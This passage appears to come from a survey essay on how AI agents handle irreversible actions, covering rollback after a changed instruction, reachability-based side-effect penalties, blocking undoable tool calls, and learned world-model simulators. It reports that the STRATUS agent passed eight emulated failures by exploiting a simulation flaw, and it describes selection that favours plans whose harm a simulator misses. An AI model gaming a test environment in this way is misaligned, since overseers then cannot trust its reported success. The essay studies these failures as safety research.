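A user may also want an action undone because they have changed their mind, a case Zhai and colleagues study in *Revisable by Design*. If the operations agent has deleted the last copy of a contract and its supervisor then asks for it, no planner can satisfy that instruction. According to the paper's main proposition, when a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent can undo the action, usually at little cost. If the action is compensable, some cost is unavoidable. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the instruction.

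The proposition follows directly from the definitions of the classes. In practice, it means that better tools, such as a delete command with a grace period, will help where a better model won't.

A corollary about the share of reversible tools is less convincing because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. Under the corollary, if half of an agent's tools are read-only or reversible, at least half of its actions on average will carry unavoidable costs. For the operations agent, which has tools for reading, editing, sending and deleting, that means at least 50 costly actions in 100 steps. But if the agent spends 90 of those steps reading and editing, it takes only ten costly actions.

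Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for responding to a new instruction. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the instruction, keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for as much of the rest as it can, and makes a new plan. They tested the rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each method. While planning events, arranging travel or publishing reports, the agent received an instruction that contradicted something it had already done. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

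| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know it from the start (for comparison) | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the earliest conflict discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps than a full restart, with no clear difference in quality. However, it used more tokens.

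The saving depends heavily on how soon the new instruction follows the action it contradicts. The rule discards everything from the conflict onwards, so an average of 0.78 discarded steps means that the instruction nearly always arrived right after that action. In one run that Zhai and colleagues describe, the user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue after nine steps, and the agent kept eight of them. If the user had changed their mind ten steps later, the agent would have discarded about ten more.

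The tools were simulated, so no real guest received two contradictory invitations. The tool labels matter a great deal, because the rule never checks actions in the "idempotent" class for conflicts. Deleting a file also fits the formula for that class, so if a developer labelled tools by the formula, the agent would skip over its own deletions when looking for actions to undo.

### What a rollback leaves behind

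Some systems deliberately keep information from earlier attempts when they roll back. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this while restoring the agent's context and environment together. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback, and the agent returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. A company could use this kind of note to tell the agent that an email has already gone out. A second attempt with such a note is not a resample, because the agent starts with a different context. The added information helps in daily work, but testers can't count these attempts as independent trials.

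Few systems offer any of this. Only about 6% of the works coded in the survey *Always-On Agents* have any rollback mechanism. The survey describes its collection as a scoped map, not a census, so this figure isn't an estimate for deployed products. Another survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), finds that evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found one study that provides such evidence for agent applications in production.

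Better engineering would not make every effect reversible. The company can't make disclosed bank details secret again, recover the hours lost to an outage, or undo other people's reactions. If the operations agent wrongly tells a customer that their contract has ended, the customer may sign with a competitor within the hour, and a correction won't cancel the new contract. The company has to guard against these effects before the agent acts.

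### Learning the way back

Robotics researchers have tried training robots to stay in states they can recover from. In *Leave no Trace*, the 2017 paper that criticized manual resets, a robot learns two policies, one for its task and one for returning to the start. The return policy comes with an estimate of how well it would do from any given state. Before each action, the robot checks this estimate, and if getting back looks too difficult, it abandons the attempt and returns to the start. For example, a robot arm pushing a cup across a table would stop as the cup neared the edge.

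The estimate has to come from experience, which normally includes some failures. A robot may knock several cups off the table before it learns where the edge is, but a person can put them back. The operations agent would have to delete several last copies to learn in the same way, and nobody could restore them. A learned reset policy therefore reduces the number of outside resets needed during training but doesn't eliminate them.

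Another approach learns from recordings. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that estimates which of two states usually comes first. In a set of videos, a glass is always whole before it is broken, so breaking it is probably irreversible. A lamp goes from on to off and from off to on, so switching it is probably reversible. The method needs no labels, but it measures whether anyone reversed a change in the recordings, not whether anyone could. If nobody at a company has ever restored an archived record, archiving will look as permanent as deletion.

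### Penalising the loss of options

Developers can also subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it closes off options. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*, usually the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/*N*) × the sum over all *N* states *x* of max(0, *R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*))

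*R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. A finer version also gives lower values for longer routes.

Suppose the operations agent's environment has four states, because it consists of one record, which exists or doesn't, and one draft, which is old or new. The agent can still reach all four states if it does nothing or if it edits the draft, so the penalty for editing is 0. If it deletes the last copy of the record, it can no longer reach the two states in which the record exists, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the deletion earns a reward of 0.3 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the total is −0.2 and the agent keeps the record. With a weight of 0.5, the total is +0.05 and the agent deletes it.

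This penalty counts all states equally, so losing a spam message adds as much to it as losing a contract. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If one of those goals is to produce the contract on request, deleting the contract reduces the agent's ability to do so from 1 to 0, which adds 1 to the penalty. Gains count as well as losses, so an agent that gave itself administrator rights would also be penalized. Turner and colleagues found that the penalty could discourage side effects in small grid worlds even when the goals were chosen at random.

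One objection is that useful work is often irreversible. Sending an invoice permanently removes every state in which the customer hasn't received it. In a toy environment like the one above, the penalty for this is ½, the same as for deleting the last copy of a record. If both actions also have a reward of 0.3, no penalty weight will make the agent send invoices and keep records. Developers would have to specify which lost options matter, which is most of what they hoped the penalty would determine without their input.

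Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Suppose a backup expires at midnight unless the agent renews it. If the agent does nothing, the environment ends up in the baseline state, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0 even though the backup is permanently lost. Attainable utility preservation does worse because it penalises renewing the backup at the last moment before midnight. Renewal preserves an ability that the agent would lose by doing nothing, and the method counts that difference as a side effect. Using the starting state as the baseline would penalise the loss of the backup, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop a colleague from deliberately deleting records.

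Neither penalty covers disclosure unless the developers include what other people know in the description of the state. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats disclosure as a separate part of the label it proposes for each tool. This seems right, because sending a customer's bank details to a stranger leaves every record in the company's database unchanged.

### Blocking what can't be undone

POLAR is a recent test of the simplest form of avoidance, which is to refuse any action that cannot be undone. An expert first lists what would undo each tool's effects. When an agent proposes a call, the system searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo it in the current state. The system gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensation scores less depending on what it loses, and an irreversible step scores 0. The system blocks any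 call that scores below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested this on six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and setting. Average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The table shows average reward without and with blocking for a small model and one of the stronger ones.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
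|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

The four weaker models all improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones got worse on both airline and retail tasks. One plausible explanation is that a weak agent's irreversible actions are often mistakes, while a strong agent's are more often what the customer asked for, so blocking the strong agent's actions mostly interferes with the task. Kang and colleagues treat explanations of this kind as possibilities, not established mechanisms.

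The experiment gives better evidence about the drawbacks of avoidance than about its benefits because, as Kang and colleagues point out, task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the system prevented. If an agent wrongly cancels one flight in 1,000, preventing that error barely changes the average reward, however much it matters to the passenger. They also built a version that asks the user to confirm an action instead of refusing it, but have no comparable results for it.

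The list of undoing steps can be wrong too. Kang and colleagues had a person write theirs, so its assumptions can be inspected, but they may still be wrong. Many tools come with labels from their makers. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, lets makers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* notes that the standard warns users not to trust these labels unless they trust the source.

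Blocking prevents a disclosure or an upsetting email only if the list marks that action as irreversible. It can do nothing about lost time and often adds to it, since a customer whose refund the system has blocked is still waiting.

### Rehearsing on a learned copy

The company might prefer to find out what a particular action would do. A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. As with a sandbox, the company can restart it from the same state any number of times, but doesn't have to build it by hand.

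WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early method for simulating a web agent's actions before it takes them. A language model describes what would probably happen after each of several possible clicks, a scorer rates the imagined results, and the agent carries out the most promising click on the real site. Unlike tree search on a live site, this never requires the agent to return to an earlier state.

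In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a world model to train a web agent. They fine-tuned a model with about 120 billion parameters on recorded browsing to predict how a page would change after an action. An agent with 8 billion parameters then practised on the predicted pages for up to five steps at a time, and a model judged whether it had completed the task. Recorded expert runs on real sites replaced half of the simulated ones. The agent didn't use the live web during training, so it couldn't accidentally buy anything or change anyone's account.

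DynaWeb's trained agent completed 31.0% of tasks on WebArena, compared with 26.7% for the best alternative tested, which had learned from its own exploration of websites. An agent that used a world model only to look ahead while working, as WebDreamer does, completed 22.4%. On the live websites of WebVoyager, DynaWeb's agent completed 38.7%, the exploration-trained agent 32.6% and the look-ahead agent 25.6%, although Ding and colleagues report 35.4% for DynaWeb in another comparison.

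Training only on simulated pages left the agent performing worse than one that had only imitated recorded examples. Results improved substantially once about 40% of the training data came from real sites. The simulator also needed training on real browsing. When the same large model served as the simulator without that training, the agent's success rate on WebArena was only 20.9%.

Errors build up over a long simulation. DynaWeb's simulator matched the recorded change 97% of the time when an action altered only part of the page. About 36% of actions led to a completely different page, and the simulator predicted about 12% of those pages entirely wrong, or roughly one step in 23 overall. If such errors are independent, a five-step simulation contains at least one entirely wrong prediction about 20% of the time, and a 20-step simulation about 59% of the time. This fits the finding that agents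 learned best from simulations of four or five steps, which is far fewer than a task like deleting 500 duplicate records takes.

### Choosing the simulator's mistakes

Simulation errors do more harm when the agent picks the action with the best simulated result, because the simulator often overestimates that action's result. The same problem occurs in best-of-n sampling with an unreliable scorer.

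Suppose 2% of the operations agent's plans would destroy a last copy, and the simulator misses the loss in one in ten of those plans. Suppose also that a plan with a missed loss always looks best, because skipping the backup check makes it the fastest. If the agent simulates a single plan and carries it out only if no harm appears, the chance of harm falls from 2% to 0.2%. If it simulates eight plans and picks the best, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁸, or 1.6%. With 11 plans, the chance is slightly above 2%, so carrying out the first plan without simulation would be safer. With 100 plans, it is 18%.

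Real plans don't always turn out so badly, since a harmful plan may have no advantage over a safe one. But selection of this kind has already happened by accident. On ITBench, a second set of emulated cloud failures, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. In eight problems, it took advantage of an inaccuracy in the simulation, where restarting the affected component made the artificial fault disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real failures with lasting causes, such as a wrong setting.

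Training against a simulator carries the same risk over many more attempts, because every update makes the agent more likely to do whatever the simulator rewards. Training on simulated pages alone gave poor results, which is consistent with this, though Ding and colleagues attribute them more generally to invented content and accumulating errors.

### Harms that the simulator has never seen

A learned simulator is least reliable at predicting rare, permanent harms because its training data contains hardly any examples of them. If one recorded action in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable, a collection of 100,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no such case. If it contains one, the simulator can get that case wrong and still have excellent average accuracy. Cleaning the data may make this worse. Ding and colleagues removed recordings with errors or inconsistent changes, which is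 sensible for learning how websites normally behave, but it could easily have removed runs that broke something.

More data wouldn't solve the problem if the harm is invisible at the time. DynaWeb's simulator predicts the visible content of a page. After a deletion, the page shows "Record deleted" whether or not the record had a backup, so even a perfect prediction of the page wouldn't show the agent that the deletion was permanent. The judge then evaluates only whether the agent completed its task, so it would count the run as a success.

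The company can supply some of the missing facts by hand. A database query can give the simulator a list of which records have backups, and a written rule can assign a large loss to deleting a record without one. This works for harms that someone has thought of. It is similar to blocking the action outright, but has the advantage that the rule can take into account the outcome of a whole plan.

Simulating an action works better for keeping information private than for predicting how people will respond. An agent can rehearse an email to a customer a thousand times on the company's own computers without disclosing anything to the customer. But the customer's response may depend on facts that appear in no record, such as an offer a competitor made that morning. Rehearsing also takes time, and its result, like a supervisor's approval, can go out of date before the agent acts.
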